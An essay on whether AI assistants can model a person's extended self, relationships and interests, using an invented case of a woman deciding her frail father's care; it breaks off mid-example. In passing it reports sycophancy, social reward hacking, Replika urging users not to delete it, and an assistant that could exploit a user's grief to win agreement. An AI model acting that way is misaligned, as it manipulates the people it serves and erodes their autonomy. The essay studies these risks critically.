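# Empathy in AI systems: whether a machine can model a person's extended self and social world and act for them

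## What empathy is, and what an agent must know to act for someone

Empathy is a set of capacities for understanding what another person is going through, sharing the feeling, or wanting to help. The psychologist Edward Titchener introduced the English word in 1909 to translate the German *Einfühlung* ("feeling into"). Researchers have never agreed on what it covers. In *Empathy*, Cuff, Brown and colleagues (2014) found forty-three distinct definitions in a search not meant to be exhaustive. Artificial empathy is the effort to give machines some version of these capacities. Research on it began in the early 1990s with robots and animated characters that reacted to a person's face and voice, and now includes AI assistants that answer messages and make arrangements for someone. Such an assistant has to know much more than how people feel, as an invented case shows.

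Ana is recovering from surgery. Her sister Ruth knows about the operation, but their father and Ana's employer do not. Their father can no longer live alone, and Ruth has written to ask whether he could move in with Ana. The alternative is a paid live-in carer in his own home, but Ana promised her mother, who has since died, that she would not leave him to strangers. Ana's AI assistant can read her messages and calendar, and it must answer Ruth.

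A polite reply would take no knowledge of Ana at all. A good one depends on several things:

- how far her recovery has got, and whether she could look after a frail man without harming herself;
- what she wants, and whether that is also good for her (she might say yes at once and pay for it with her health);
- what the promise amounts to. A carer is a stranger on the first day and perhaps no longer one after three months, and it is not obvious whether Ana would see it that way;
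- what her father wants, since one plan takes him out of his home and the other brings someone into it;
- whether Ruth is asking or has more or less decided;
- who may learn what. Ruth may read about the surgery, but she may also forward the reply to their father;
- whether Ana wants the assistant to settle the matter, or only to write that she will ring at the weekend.

Ana is the principal, the person the assistant acts for. The assistant is her delegate because it deals with others in her name. Ruth and the father are third parties whom its answer will affect. Little on the list concerns anyone's emotions at the moment of writing.

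### Understanding, sharing and caring

Psychologists commonly divide empathy into components. Cognitive empathy is working out what another person thinks, feels or wants. Affective empathy is feeling something like what the other person feels, because they feel it. Empathic concern, or care, is wanting to help another person for their own sake. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) uses nearly the same division, but calls the components cognitive, emotional and motivational empathy. A friend of Ana's with all three would see that refusing her father will make her feel guilty, would feel some of that guilt too, and would want things to turn out well for her. The components usually occur together, so we have to look at slightly unusual people to see that they are separate.

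A con artist can understand his victim without feeling for her. He must know what she hopes for and what would make her suspicious, and he uses this knowledge to take her savings. The primatologist Frans de Waal gave the fraudster Bernie Madoff as an example, in a comment on *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009), by the psychologist Daniel Batson. De Waal said that Madoff could put himself in other people's shoes to exploit them, and that nobody would call him empathic. He also called Madoff a psychopath, but psychopathy may not fit the example so well. *Understanding empathy deficits and emotion dysregulation in psychopathy* cites two meta-analyses that found deficits in both reading others (cognitive empathy) and feeling with them (affective empathy), with the affective deficit only slightly worse, although many researchers have held that psychopathic people lack only the second.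 Other evidence also supports treating the two as separate components. Cuff and colleagues note that autistic people often have average affective empathy and weaker cognitive empathy, and *Dissociating cognitive and affective empathy across psychopathy dimensions* points to brain-imaging meta-analyses that found two separate but interacting networks. People who aren't psychopaths can also use their understanding of others against them. Batson remarked in the same exchange that a skilled negotiator or chess player takes the opponent's perspective in order to defeat him.

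Infants show something close to the opposite: they often cry when another baby cries, although they can hardly have worked out what is wrong. Early experiments found that three-day-old babies cried more at the cry of another newborn than at white noise or an artificial cry. Sceptics replied that crying may simply be an unpleasant sound. Vreden, Renner and colleagues (2025), in *Contagious Crying Revisited*, tested this with 313 infants aged ten to eleven months in Uganda and the United Kingdom. The infants heard minute-long recordings of other babies crying, laughing and babbling, and of an artificial siren edited to swell and fade as crying does. A thermal camera tracked the temperature of the nose tip, which shifts with emotional arousal, while a webcam recorded behaviour. Crying produced larger temperature changes than the siren or the babbling, and stronger behavioural reactions than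 the siren, so the unpleasantness of the noise does not explain everything. However, the temperature measure counted rises and falls alike, and laughter also produced larger changes than the siren, so this measure alone is evidence of arousal but not specifically of distress.

People can feel concern for someone without sharing that person's feelings. An official who handles benefit claims might stay late to fix a widow's claim after she sends in the wrong form, because otherwise she would go a month without money. He does not share her grief, and might do the job worse if he did. Batson gives the example of an unconscious accident victim, for whom people feel concern even though the victim feels nothing they could share. Concern does not depend on similarity either. In an experiment that Batson reports, women students read about the rehabilitation of "Kayla", who was a student like themselves,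 a small child, a dog or a puppy, depending on the version. They rated the student as most similar to themselves but felt least concern for her: 4.25 on a seven-point scale, against 5.42 for the child, 5.22 for the dog and 4.84 for the puppy.

Questionnaire results are consistent with this. Jordan, Amir and Bloom (2016), in *Are empathy and concern psychologically distinct?*, measured people's tendency to feel what others feel and, separately, their concern for others' welfare. Factor analysis, which groups answers that vary together, put the two on different factors. Concern predicted cooperative and generous behaviour, while shared feeling either did not predict it or predicted slightly less of it. These are correlations between traits, so they do not prove that shared feeling never leads anyone to help. Bloom (2017), in *Empathy and Its Discontents*, grants that it can, but regards compassion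 as the better guide because shared feeling is narrow, biased and exhausting. LaFrance, in a reply to Bloom, objected that he had reduced empathy to shared pain, when it also includes understanding a person's circumstances. They disagree partly about what the word "empathy" means. Someone answering Ruth mostly needs to understand her circumstances.

The official's motive is hard to classify. If he corrects the form only because the rules require it, Batson would class his motive as "principlism", loyalty to a moral principle, rather than concern for the widow. Batson also defines empathic concern as an emotion that includes sympathy and tenderness. An official who wanted the widow to be well off but felt nothing would fall outside that definition, though he would still be moved to help her for her own sake. Whether such a motive can exist without feeling is still disputed, and the answer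 matters a good deal for machines.

### Sympathy, contagion and theory of mind

Sympathy, in most current psychology, is another name for empathic concern. Cuff and colleagues borrow the distinction that empathy is feeling *as* the other person does, while sympathy is feeling *for* them. Someone who becomes sad on seeing a sad friend is empathizing, while someone who becomes worried about the friend is sympathizing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy* entry adds personal distress, in which another's trouble simply makes the observer feel bad. An observer who feels this way may well want to leave the room.

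The crying babies show emotional contagion, which is catching a feeling without recognizing whose it is. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) adopts de Vignemont and Singer's definition of empathy, which requires a feeling that matches the other person's, arises from observing or considering them, and comes with an awareness that they are its source. A baby who mistakes another's distress for her own doesn't meet the last condition, so she isn't showing affective empathy in the full sense. Her crying is still evidence that feelings can pass between people with very little understanding.

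Theory of mind is the general ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to predict their behaviour from these. Cognitive empathy applies that ability to a particular person, though the boundary between the two is not sharp. Cuff and colleagues would keep the word "empathy" for emotional matters, so a teacher who sees which step a pupil has misunderstood would have "empathic understanding" instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a different doubt. Someone who knows that a woman has depression, and infers from general knowledge of the illness that she is sad, counts as having cognitive empathy, although he has not tried to see things from her side. A language model has been trained on an enormous amount of text about people in general, so one would expect it to do well at this kind of inference, but that does not establish that it can understand a particular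 person such as Ana.

### What engineers mean by artificial empathy

Empathy in AI usually means detecting a person's emotion and responding suitably. Tahir, Shah and Abu-Khalaf (2023), in *Artificial Empathy Classification*, describe a standard workflow in which the system recognizes an emotion from video or text, analyses it to choose a course of action, and carries out the response. Lim and Yalçin (2026), in *Your Robot Will Feel You Now*, likewise describe computational empathy as simulating empathic responses by recognizing and responding to emotional states. They note that the field has worked on how machines express emotion, not on whether they feel it. One of their examples shows a limit of this definition. MAX, an animated character that played a game against people, cheered when its human opponent won, and players found this strange. The cheering suited the winner's mood but not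 MAX's role as an opponent.

*From Encoding to Generation* (Bollepally, Yamauchi and West, 2026) goes further and defines affective empathy as generating an appropriate response, which removes shared feeling from the term. The study tested Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, on short texts that crowdworkers had written about emotional situations. A probe (a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity) picked the right emotion out of ten for 63.6 per cent of new descriptions. Guessing would give 10 per cent, but a classifier that looked only at the words used reached 54.6 per cent. The model then wrote replies, and its internal representations of these were less similar to the user's emotion than its representations of the user's own words. Cosine similarity, which measures how closely two directions align, fell from 0.239 to 0.125 on average, with the largest drops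 for "angry" and "furious". This does not look like a failure of empathy, since a good reply to a furious person is seldom furious. The texts were also simple statements such as "I just got laid off from my job", so the model did not have to consider anyone's family or plans.

A broader definition of artificial empathy, from marketing research, covers any machine's ability to predict a person's internal state, whether thought, feeling or physical condition, from signals such as face, voice and gesture, or to predict how the person will react to something. Ana's assistant would certainly need some of this ability, but neither definition mentions a person's relationships or lasting interests. A system could detect the worry in Ruth's message, answer warmly that of course their father can come, and meet the usual definition while doing Ana serious harm. It could also meet the broader one by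 correctly predicting that Ana will feel relief on reading a "yes". Predicting Ana's reactions does require knowing about her father and her promise, so the broader definition includes relationships indirectly. But the aim would still be to forecast her state accurately, and what is good for her over the next year is not a state that a machine could detect from such signals.

### What an assistant is

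Ana's assistant consists of a language model and the software around it. A language model is a neural network trained to continue text, then trained further to give useful replies. On its own, it uses only its training and the text it is given, so no information about Ana carries over from one conversation to the next. With memory, the software saves notes or earlier exchanges and later adds the relevant ones to the model's text. With tool access, the model can write commands, such as a calendar search or an instruction to send a message, which the software then executes. The system's person model is everything it stores or computes about Ana and uses to predict or serve her. Memory lets the person model grow over months, along with any errors in it, and tools let the assistant act on those errors, for example by sending Ruth a mistaken message.

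In late 2026 people use such assistants to draft and answer mail, arrange appointments, look things up and talk through their troubles. Festor and colleagues cite surveys from 2025 in which 52 per cent of American teenagers regularly used AI as a conversation partner and a third of people in the United Kingdom had used it for emotional support. These figures don't show how many people let an assistant answer a sister for them, which is a larger step than talking to it themselves.

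### Representing, acting, empathizing

Three questions about Ana's assistant are easy to confuse. Can a machine represent everything the case involves, including the promise, the secret and the father's attachment to his home? Can it act well on what it represents? If it did both, would that be empathy?

Answering yes to one of these questions doesn't settle the others. The trickster represents his victim accurately and robs her. An assistant that knew almost nothing about Ana could still act well by telling Ruth that Ana will answer for herself. If an assistant understood everything and wrote just the right reply, engineers who define empathy as a suitable response would call it empathetic. De Waal would not, because he thinks no one calls a reaction empathy unless it has an emotional component. Test scores are unlikely to settle this disagreement. *Heartificial Intelligence* (2025) reports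 that language models did well on standardized tests of cognitive empathy but scored significantly below human participants on affective empathy. But a model's answers on such a test are also generated text, and it is unclear what a low score measures in a system that may have no feelings to report.

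## What belongs to a person's extended self

A person's extended self is the people, things, places, groups and causes that they count as part of who they are. Ana's assistant cannot tell what she would lose by giving Ruth a particular answer unless it knows what her extended self includes. Her father is probably part of it, and her promise to her mother may be too. Her employer probably isn't, although her work might be.

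### Me and mine

The psychologist William James gave the classic account in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). He found it hard to separate what a man calls "me" from what he calls "mine", because people feel and act about their children, their reputation and their work much as they do about their own bodies. James wrote that a man's self, in the widest sense, is everything he can call his, including his yacht and his bank account. According to James, the man feels triumphant when these things prosper and dejected when they dwindle, though not equally for each.

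James called the physical part of the self the material self. The body is at its centre, followed by clothes, the immediate family, the home and then other property. The closest possessions are those their owner has put the most labour into, and he thought that few men could lose a lifelong collection of insects without feeling annihilated. Losing any possession is distressing partly because the owner must do without whatever it would have brought, but James held that the owner also feels he has shrunk as a person. This feeling seems a better test of what belongs to the self than triumph and dejection. A man who has bet a month's wages on a horse is elated when it wins, but he loses no part of himself if its owner sells it abroad the next day. A retired carpenter whose workshop burns down may be fully reimbursed by his insurers and still feel that part of him has gone.

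James's social self is the recognition a person gets from others. He wrote that, strictly speaking, a man has as many social selves as there are people who carry an image of him in their minds, but in practice he has one for each group whose opinion he cares about. Ana's colleagues see her as healthy, while Ruth sees her as a patient. An assistant that told her employer about the operation would damage the self her colleagues know, even if everything it said were true.

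People also have some choice about what they include in their extended self. James staked his self-worth on being a psychologist and was mortified if others knew more psychology than he did, but his ignorance of Greek did not trouble him. He defined self-esteem as success divided by pretensions, so a person can raise it by achieving more or by giving up a claim. The Stoics protected themselves by no longer counting as theirs whatever they could not control. Sympathetic people instead count more as theirs, which James said often makes the outline of their self uncertain, and a family tree or a list of belongings would not be enough to determine it.

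A century after James, the consumer researcher Russell Belk applied the idea to what people buy and keep. *Possessions and the Extended Self* (Belk, 1988) presented a variety of evidence that possessions both contribute to people's identities and reflect them. Belk's extended self also includes other people, places, things a group owns together, and body parts. Joel Cohen objected in *An Over-Extended Self?* (1989) that the concept gave no clear way to tell a possession that is part of the self from one that merely matters to its owner. The objection has some force for anyone building a person model, because Ana's bank statements would show what she has bought and what it cost, but not which possessions she would grieve to lose.

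### Other people in the self

James listed wives and children beside horses and yachts, which makes them sound like property. The psychologist Arthur Aron and his colleagues gave a more careful account. They proposed that people in a close relationship include the other person in themselves, treating that person's resources, perspectives and identity as partly their own. In one of their experiments, published in 1991, married people decided as fast as they could whether a trait described them. They were slower when the trait was true of only one spouse, as though the spouse's traits interfered with judging their own. Familiarity might explain some of the delay, since people know a great deal about a spouse whether or not they include that person in themselves.

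In 1992, Aron's group published the Inclusion of Other in the Self scale, a simple measure of how close one person feels to another. It shows seven pairs of circles, which range from barely touching to almost completely overlapping. In each pair, one circle represents the self and the other represents the other person. People pick the pair that best describes their relationship, and their choices agree fairly well with much longer questionnaires about closeness. But the scale gives only a single number, based on one person's view of the relationship. Ana might pick the same pair for Ruth and for her father, although she told Ruth about the surgery and kept it from him. An exhausted carer might pick a large overlap and wish it were smaller.

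Hazel Markus and Shinobu Kitayama argued in *Culture and the Self* (1991) that people differ in how they understand themselves. Someone with an independent self-understanding sees themselves as a separate individual with their own traits and aims, and values other people from that standpoint. Someone with an interdependent self-understanding sees their relationships and their place in a group as part of who they are. If Ana is like this, asking her what she wants "leaving the family aside" may not produce a truer answer, because much of what she wants concerns the family. Markus and Kitayama associated the independent view with North America and the interdependent one with Japan and much of the rest of the world. In a 2016 study of many countries, Vivian Vignoles and colleagues found that self-understanding varies along several separate dimensions, with no simple contrast between the West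 and everyone else. An assistant that guessed Ana's self-understanding from her nationality would therefore often be wrong.

Many feminist philosophers have argued that autonomy, the capacity to run one's life by one's own reasons, depends on such ties. *Relational Autonomy* (2000), edited by Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar, collects several of their positions. People learn to weigh reasons with the help of others, and Ana learned partly from the parents whose claims she now has to weigh. These philosophers disagree about which ties leave a person autonomous. On procedural accounts, Ana decides for herself if she has properly reflected on her promise and still stands by it. On substantive accounts this may not be enough, because if she grew up hearing that a daughter's health matters less than her father's comfort, her reflection may simply repeat that lesson. But substantive accounts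 allow outsiders to overrule a woman's considered choice in the name of her own autonomy. An assistant that adopted one would be overruling Ana because of a theory about her childhood. The procedural account looks like the safer guide for a machine, even though it will sometimes accept a decision that was determined by her upbringing.

Henry Rosemont and Roger Ames give a modern Confucian account that ties the self even more closely to others. They hold that a person consists of roles, such as daughter, sister and colleague, with no separate self underneath. Ana would then have no private interest to weigh against being a daughter, only better and worse ways of being one. She could still say no. In the *Analects*, the collected sayings of Confucius and his followers, a son may gently object to what his parents do, provided he stays respectful if they don't listen. A good daughter might likewise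 tell her father that she is too ill to look after him. Critics object that there must be someone apart from the roles who can judge a role and leave it. One reply is that people criticize one role from within another, as a nurse might notice that her own family is wearing her out. This reply works less well for a person whose roles all lie inside one oppressive household.

### Extended self and extended mind

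The extended mind is a different idea with a confusingly similar name. Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that parts of a person's thinking can lie outside the body. Their argument compares two people who want to visit a museum, and runs roughly as follows:

1. Inga hears about an exhibition, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. She believed this about the museum even before she thought of it, because the information was in her memory, ready for use.
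2. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He hears about the exhibition, looks up the address and goes there.
3. The entry in the notebook does for Otto what the stored memory does for Inga. Together with his wish to see the exhibition, it explains why he walks to 53rd Street.
4. What makes something a belief is the part it plays in guiding a person's reasoning and action, and it doesn't matter whether it is inside the skull.
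5. Otto therefore believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, and the notebook is part of his mind.

Clark and Chalmers count Otto's notebook as part of his mind because he has it with him constantly, can consult it easily and trusts it without checking. He also accepted each entry at some earlier time, though they left open whether this condition is necessary. They did not mean that every reference book is part of its reader's mind.

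Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa made the best-known objection. They argued that Otto's dependence on a notebook doesn't make it part of his mind, just as a pianist depends on a piano for every note but the piano does none of the musical thinking. They added that human memory has features that notebooks lack, such as better recall of the first and last items on a list. Clark replied that the argument rests on the role the information plays (premise 4), not on dependence alone, and that a creature whose memory worked quite differently from ours could still have beliefs. This seems to answer the objection about dependence, but it leaves open how closely the notebook must resemble human memory to count as memory. People who require a close resemblance can still reject premise 4.

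If Clark and Chalmers are right, Otto's notebook is part of his mind, but he may not identify with it. He may even hate it, because it reminds him of his illness several times an hour. If someone copied every entry into a new notebook, he could throw the old one away without regret, and if a cure were found, he might burn them both. Clark and Chalmers did suggest that an extended mind brings an extended self with it, since the information in the notebook is central to who Otto is as a thinker. But Otto could accept that claim about how he works and still hate the notebook.

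*Affective artificial agents as sui generis affective artifacts*, by Facchin and Zanotti, describes Inga, who toys with her engagement ring when she wants to think tenderly of her life with Otto, who gave it to her. An identical ring would not have the same meaning for her. The ring stores no information, such as a museum's address, yet she may feel that it is part of herself. The paper distinguishes this feeling from the stronger claim that the ring really is part of her, which would need its own defence. A person model can serve Inga without settling that claim, as long as it recognises that she would not accept a replacement.

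### Hard cases

An assistant cannot infer whether a thing belongs to a person's extended self from its use, price or information content. Suppose a widower keeps his wife's letters in a drawer he has not opened for ten years. He doesn't use the letters, and nobody would buy them. An assistant asked to clear the house might scan them and send the paper for recycling. He would still have every word, but he would have lost something he counted as part of himself. The letters' place in his life may also change. If he remarries, he may want them out of the house and still be horrified at the thought of destroying them.

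Suppose a woman has not spoken to her brother for twelve years. On Aron's scale, she would probably choose the circles that barely touch. Then a newspaper reports that he has gone to prison for fraud, and she is ashamed to go to work. James would have expected this, since he wrote that when our family do wrong, "it is our shame". Someone can be a large part of a person's self even when contact and affection are both low. A Confucian would add that he is her brother however she feels. None of this gives an assistant a reason to arrange a reconciliation, because she may see the shame as left over from a family she was right to leave.

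Football supporters say "we lost" about matches they did not play in. The tie is one-sided, since the club does not know most of them and owes them little. It's also hard to say exactly what they include in themselves, because the players, the manager and the owner all change. In 2002, Wimbledon FC got permission to move to Milton Keynes, about ninety kilometres away. Many supporters founded a new club, AFC Wimbledon, and supported that instead, so a person model that identified their club by its registered company would have been wrong about which team they supported.

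Including someone in a person's extended self does not merge their interests. Suppose a baker thinks of his daughter as part of himself and wants her to take over the shop, but she wants to study abroad. Her leaving would be a real loss to him, but it may be the best thing for her. If his assistant treated her simply as part of him, it might write to the university on her behalf and decline the place. Nor can the assistant infer how much of herself she sees in the bakery from how much of himself he sees in her. It needs to record her interests separately, and how much her good counts among his interests is a further question.

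The hardest case is probably a group that someone wants to leave. A man who grew up in a strict religious community, where he met all his friends and learned every song he knows by heart, may have privately decided to leave it. The community would still seem to be the largest part of him by every outward sign, and a model built from his calendar would keep accepting invitations to its meetings. Such a model leaves out endorsement, meaning whether he wants the tie to be his. Asking him directly may not get a simple answer, because he may want to keep the songs but not the rules, and his answer may depend on who is likely to hear it.

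An entry for Ana's father would need all of these items, and her messages and calendar could mislead the assistant about each.

| What to record | For Ana's father | How the evidence could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Whether Ana counts him as part of who she is | Few messages may only mean that they talk by telephone |
| Degree | How much of herself she would lose if he were unhappy | Frequent contact may reflect his frailty more than her attachment |
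| Direction | Whether he sees her in the same way, and what he wants | Most of what the assistant reads about him may come from Ruth |
| Change over time | Whether her mother's death or the surgery altered the tie | Years of older messages outnumber those since the operation |
| Endorsement | Whether she wants to be the daughter who takes him in | A dutiful message and a willing one can use the same words |

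Ana could correct such entries if she saw them. She might also find some hard to fill in, and her answer to the last might change while she thought about it.

### What being modelled does to the self

Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou (2025), in *The Intercepted Self*, doubt that the extended self is fixed before an assistant describes it, as we have assumed so far. On their relational view, a self is continually being formed through exchange with other people, places and tools, and its preferences come out of that process. A system that predicts what someone will do and does it first can therefore change that person. They call this interception, and look for it in three spheres of the self.

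The outermost sphere of the extended self is externalised output, the things a person makes or sets going. People put little of themselves into a form letter, so little is lost if a machine writes it. For a first draft or an original piece of work, Schiller and colleagues ask whether people can feel that they own a result they lacked the knowledge to produce. The contextual sphere is the situation a person acts from, including their surroundings, relationships, conversations, emails and calendar. An assistant that answers messages helps to maintain this sphere and therefore to shape it. A human secretary does this too, but Schiller and colleagues point out that a secretary has her own position, whereas an AI assistant has only the user's. Ana's secretary, for example, might have looked after her own father and have something to say about it. The innermost sphere is self-relating, in which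 people work out what they desire and who they are. A companion chatbot, the example given for this sphere, may draw out desires that a person's other relationships would not have produced.

Schiller and colleagues foresee two ways this could go wrong. An assistant might keep serving the preferences it has already recorded, making it harder for people to notice that they want something different. They call the result the "essentialist self 2.0". Suppose Ana has agreed to almost everything her sister Ruth has asked for since they were girls. Her assistant learns this and says yes for her, so Ana goes on being the sister who always agrees. Alternatively, a system might learn to exploit how changeable people are and keep adapting to whatever holds their attention.

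They also worry about ownership of action, and borrow a distinction from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. A willing addict and an unwilling addict both take the drug, but only the willing addict endorses the desire he acts on, so his action is his own in a way the unwilling addict's is not. If an assistant accurately predicts a person's plan and carries it out, the person may never have endorsed it, and may blame the machine if it goes badly. This is a philosophical argument, not a finding about users. The worry seems serious for Ana's reply to Ruth and slight for a dentist's appointment. It also depends on the assistant acting without asking, because if Ana reviews a draft first, she can endorse it or notice that she doesn't.

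*Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) reaches a related conclusion from AI safety research. Alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what they ought to do. It usually starts from a reward function, which represents what people want, and a reward signal, their feedback on whether they got it. For convenience, researchers have generally assumed that what people want is stable and comes from outside the interaction. Kirk and colleagues argue that an assistant with which someone has a lasting relationship influences both their wants and their feedback, so it changes the wants it is trying to satisfy. Socioaffective alignment means aligning a system with a person's goals while accounting for this mutual influence.

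AI assistants' influence on users is expected to grow as they become more personalized and do more on people's behalf. Users would then more easily perceive three features of human relationships in their dealings with a machine: each side's behaviour affects the other's outcomes, a replacement would not be the same, and earlier exchanges shape later ones. The user's perception is what matters, whether or not the machine feels anything. The danger is social reward hacking, in which a system uses social cues to shape someone's preferences and perceptions for short-term reward, such as longer conversations or better ratings, at the expense of long-term well-being. One example is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Another is the companion chatbot Replika's attempts to dissuade users from deleting it. Such effects can arise as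 by-products of training without anyone intending them.

A detailed model of a person would make them easier to influence. James observed that threats and pleadings move a man only if they touch one of his selves, so diplomats and monarchs first look for the "strongest principle of self-regard" in anyone they want to influence. A full record of Ana's extended self would help an assistant protect what she cares about, but the assistant could also learn from it that mentioning her mother is the surest way to make her agree.

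Kirk and colleagues describe three dilemmas that remain even without manipulation. An assistant has to weigh what the user wants now against their later good. For example, Ana would be relieved to say yes today but might be ill by spring. It has to help people choose without choosing for them, though its suggestions shape what they come to want. It also has to support them without crowding out other people. If it smooths over every disagreement between Ana and Ruth, the sisters may get worse at handling disagreements themselves. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that most experiments on how people interact with machines last a single session, so there is little direct evidence of how people's wants change over months with the same assistant.

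An assistant could also become part of the extended self that it models, although this does not seem to have happened with companion chatbots. Facchin and Zanotti reviewed interviews with regular Replika users and found that none described their companion as part of themselves. When asked how they would feel if it disappeared, users typically said they would be sad. Facchin and Zanotti give two explanations. Most users could not adapt the chatbot deeply to themselves, and the chatbot acts on its own, unlike a ring or a photograph album. The first explanation is weaker now that assistants with memory adapt to their users without any programming. The second still applies, and more strongly to an assistant that writes to one's sister on one's behalf. Interviewees might also not mention feeling that a chatbot is part of them unless someone asks.

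Researchers in human-computer interaction have studied AI less often as an extension of the person than in other roles. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of 102 papers, found that 69 treat AI as a bounded tool that stays outside the user's identity, 88 as a collaborative partner, 54 as an intimate mirror for feelings and memories, and 24 as a representative extension that speaks or acts for the person. Most papers fit more than one type, so the counts overlap. The counts also depend on judgement, because one reviewer coded all the papers using definitions the team had agreed on, and the team did not measure agreement between independent coders. The search stopped in July 2025, so the review misses more than a year in which assistants began to do much more on people's behalf.

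The reviewers also adapted Aron's circles to show how far people take an AI system's contributions into their understanding of themselves, from "separated" through "coordinated" and "integrated" to "merged". They used the circles to interpret the papers and did not ask users to choose a pair. This approach separates a system's job from its place in someone's self. In one study they describe, people saw letters from a simulated future self as representing themselves, but often saw chat-based agents with a similar purpose as friends or counsellors.

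Ana's assistant would be a representative extension, the least studied of the four types. In one study of this type, American teenagers used language models to write college application essays. These essays were less personally meaningful and less representative of the students than the ones they wrote alone, but the students thought the machine's essays were of higher quality and became less confident in their own abilities. If the same happened with family letters, Ana might approve a reply to Ruth because it was better written than hers would have been. Her approval would then be weak evidence that the reply expressed what she wanted to say.

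## A person's interests, including what they want for others

Ana could sincerely approve a reply to Ruth and still be worse off for it. A preference is what a person would choose or says they want. An interest is something good for a person or important to them, whether or not they would choose it now. A value is a standard someone uses to judge choices, such as honesty or independence. These usually agree, so an example in which all three differ has to be a little contrived.

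Suppose a vegetarian with severe anaemia is choosing between chocolate cake, liver and lentil stew in a hospital canteen. He feels like the cake. The liver would help his anaemia most, because the body absorbs iron from meat more easily than iron from plants. The stew best fits his values. An assistant that went by his past orders would get him the cake, and one that went by his blood tests would get him the liver. But eating the liver might not be good for him overall, since he might be ashamed of it for weeks. Whether it would be good for him depends on what makes anything good for a person.

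### What is good for a person

Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), sorted theories of welfare into hedonism, desire theories and objective list theories. According to hedonism, only pleasant and unpleasant experiences make a life better or worse. Suppose Ana's father is miserable with a live-in carer, and her assistant deletes his complaints before she reads them. On this view, the deletion would be good for her if she never found out. Hedonists can reply that people usually discover such deceptions and are hurt more when they do. This is a good reason for an assistant not to make a habit of such deception, but it doesn't explain what seems wrong with Ana's life if she never finds out.

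According to desire theories, a person's life goes well when they get what they want. This explains why Ana is harmed when her father isn't content, since she wants him to be. But these theories also count too many desires. Parfit imagined meeting a stranger with a serious illness and wanting him to recover. If he recovers and you never hear of it, you have got what you wanted, but your life hardly seems to have gone better. Some desire theorists therefore count only desires about a person's own life. Ana's wish for her father would probably qualify, since being his daughter is a large part of her life, but her hope that a colleague's son passes his exams would not. Others count only what people would want if they were well informed, so they would discount a "yes" from Ana if she didn't know how long her recovery would take.

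According to objective list theories, things such as health, friendship and knowledge are good for people whether or not they want them. This helps with people who have learned to want too little, such as a woman who has looked after relatives since she was fifteen and may sincerely say that she needs no time to herself. The usual objection, which Peter Railton made, is that nothing can be good for someone if it would not appeal to them even when they were fully informed and thinking clearly. An assistant that followed such a list might keep arranging dinners for someone who is content without company.

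Ana's assistant often doesn't need to choose among the three theories. If lifting her father injured her, that would be bad for her under all of them, because it would hurt, she doesn't want it, and health is on everybody's list of what is good for a person. But the assistant must record what is good for Ana separately from what she wants for other people. She may want her father to be comfortable even if that harms her health somewhat. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) draws a similar line between welfare preferences, which concern only how well a person's own life goes, and all-things-considered preferences, which also include social and moral considerations.

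### Preferences as a target

AI researchers have mostly tried to satisfy people's preferences, partly because they can collect data on them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's replies, and developers train the model to produce replies like the ones they chose. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that these people usually judge whether a reply is helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than report what they would want for themselves. For example, someone who picks the warmer of two replies to a worried sister gives developers information about warm replies in general, without telling them anything about the particular people involved.

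Their deeper objection is that preferences are not basic. A preference only ranks one option above another, and people construct such rankings from their reasons and values. Suppose Ana has turned down lunch at her father's house four times since her operation. She may be too tired to go, or she may be afraid that he will notice she can't lift a saucepan. If she is tired, she might be glad for him to visit her, but if she is hiding the surgery, a visit would be worse than the lunch. The assistant can't tell which reason she has from a record of four refusals.

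Preferences can also have gaps. Two options can be good in such different ways that a person neither prefers one nor finds them equal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of choosing between a democratic country where one risks severe poverty and a prosperous one without political freedom. Philosophers often detect such a gap by improving one option slightly. If Ana found the two plans for her father exactly equal, she would choose between them as soon as the carer in one charged twenty pounds a week less. If she is torn between her health and her promise, that saving won't settle the matter. A utility function gives every option a single number, so it can represent two options as equal but can't represent this kind of gap.

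Preferences also change over time, which makes it harder to act for someone. If Ana's preferences change because she learns something, an assistant can aim for what she would want if she already knew it. But people also change without becoming better informed. After a year of living with her father, Ana might not want to live any other way, but she might feel the same about living alone after a year of doing that, so her later satisfaction would not show that either choice had been right.

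Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling a decision in steps, in which a person evaluates the options by each value separately, weighs the values against each other as far as she can, and then decides. They would align a general-purpose assistant with an ideal of good assistance, which raises the question of what standard a delegate should follow. They largely accept a point that a defender of preferences might make, that a utility function over whole histories can include promises, changes of mind and other people's welfare, but they object that such a function can fit any behaviour. If someone buys ten apples and then two oranges, she may like apples better, or she may assign a utility of one to exactly that sequence of purchases. The second explanation fits her past purchases perfectly but doesn't help predict her next ones.

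A usable model of what Ana wants for others therefore needs some structure. The elastic self is highly structured, because it reduces her concern for each person to a distance.

### The elastic self

Srinivasa and Deshmukh (2022), in *AI and the Sense of Self*, express as a formula the idea that a self can include other people and causes. They describe the self of an agent *a* as

S(a) = (I, d, γ)

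The identity set *I* contains everything the agent identifies with, including itself. The distance *d* measures how remote each member feels to the agent. It is zero for the agent itself and larger for others. The elasticity γ (gamma), a number from 0 to 1, determines how fast identification fades with distance. A member at distance *d* gets the weight γ^d, so if γ is 0.5, someone at distance 1 counts half as much as the agent and someone at distance 2 counts a quarter as much.

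To find the agent's utility from an outcome, we multiply each member's payoff by its weight, add up the results and divide by the sum of the weights:

utility = (sum of γ^d × payoff) ÷ (sum of γ^d)

The division splits one unit of self among the members. It doesn't change which option ranks highest for a given agent, because every option has the same divisor.

Srinivasa and Deshmukh apply the formula to the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Each gets 6 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the other gets 0. A player who cares only about their own payoff should defect whatever the other does. Suppose player A identifies with player B at distance 1, so A gives B's payoff the weight γ.

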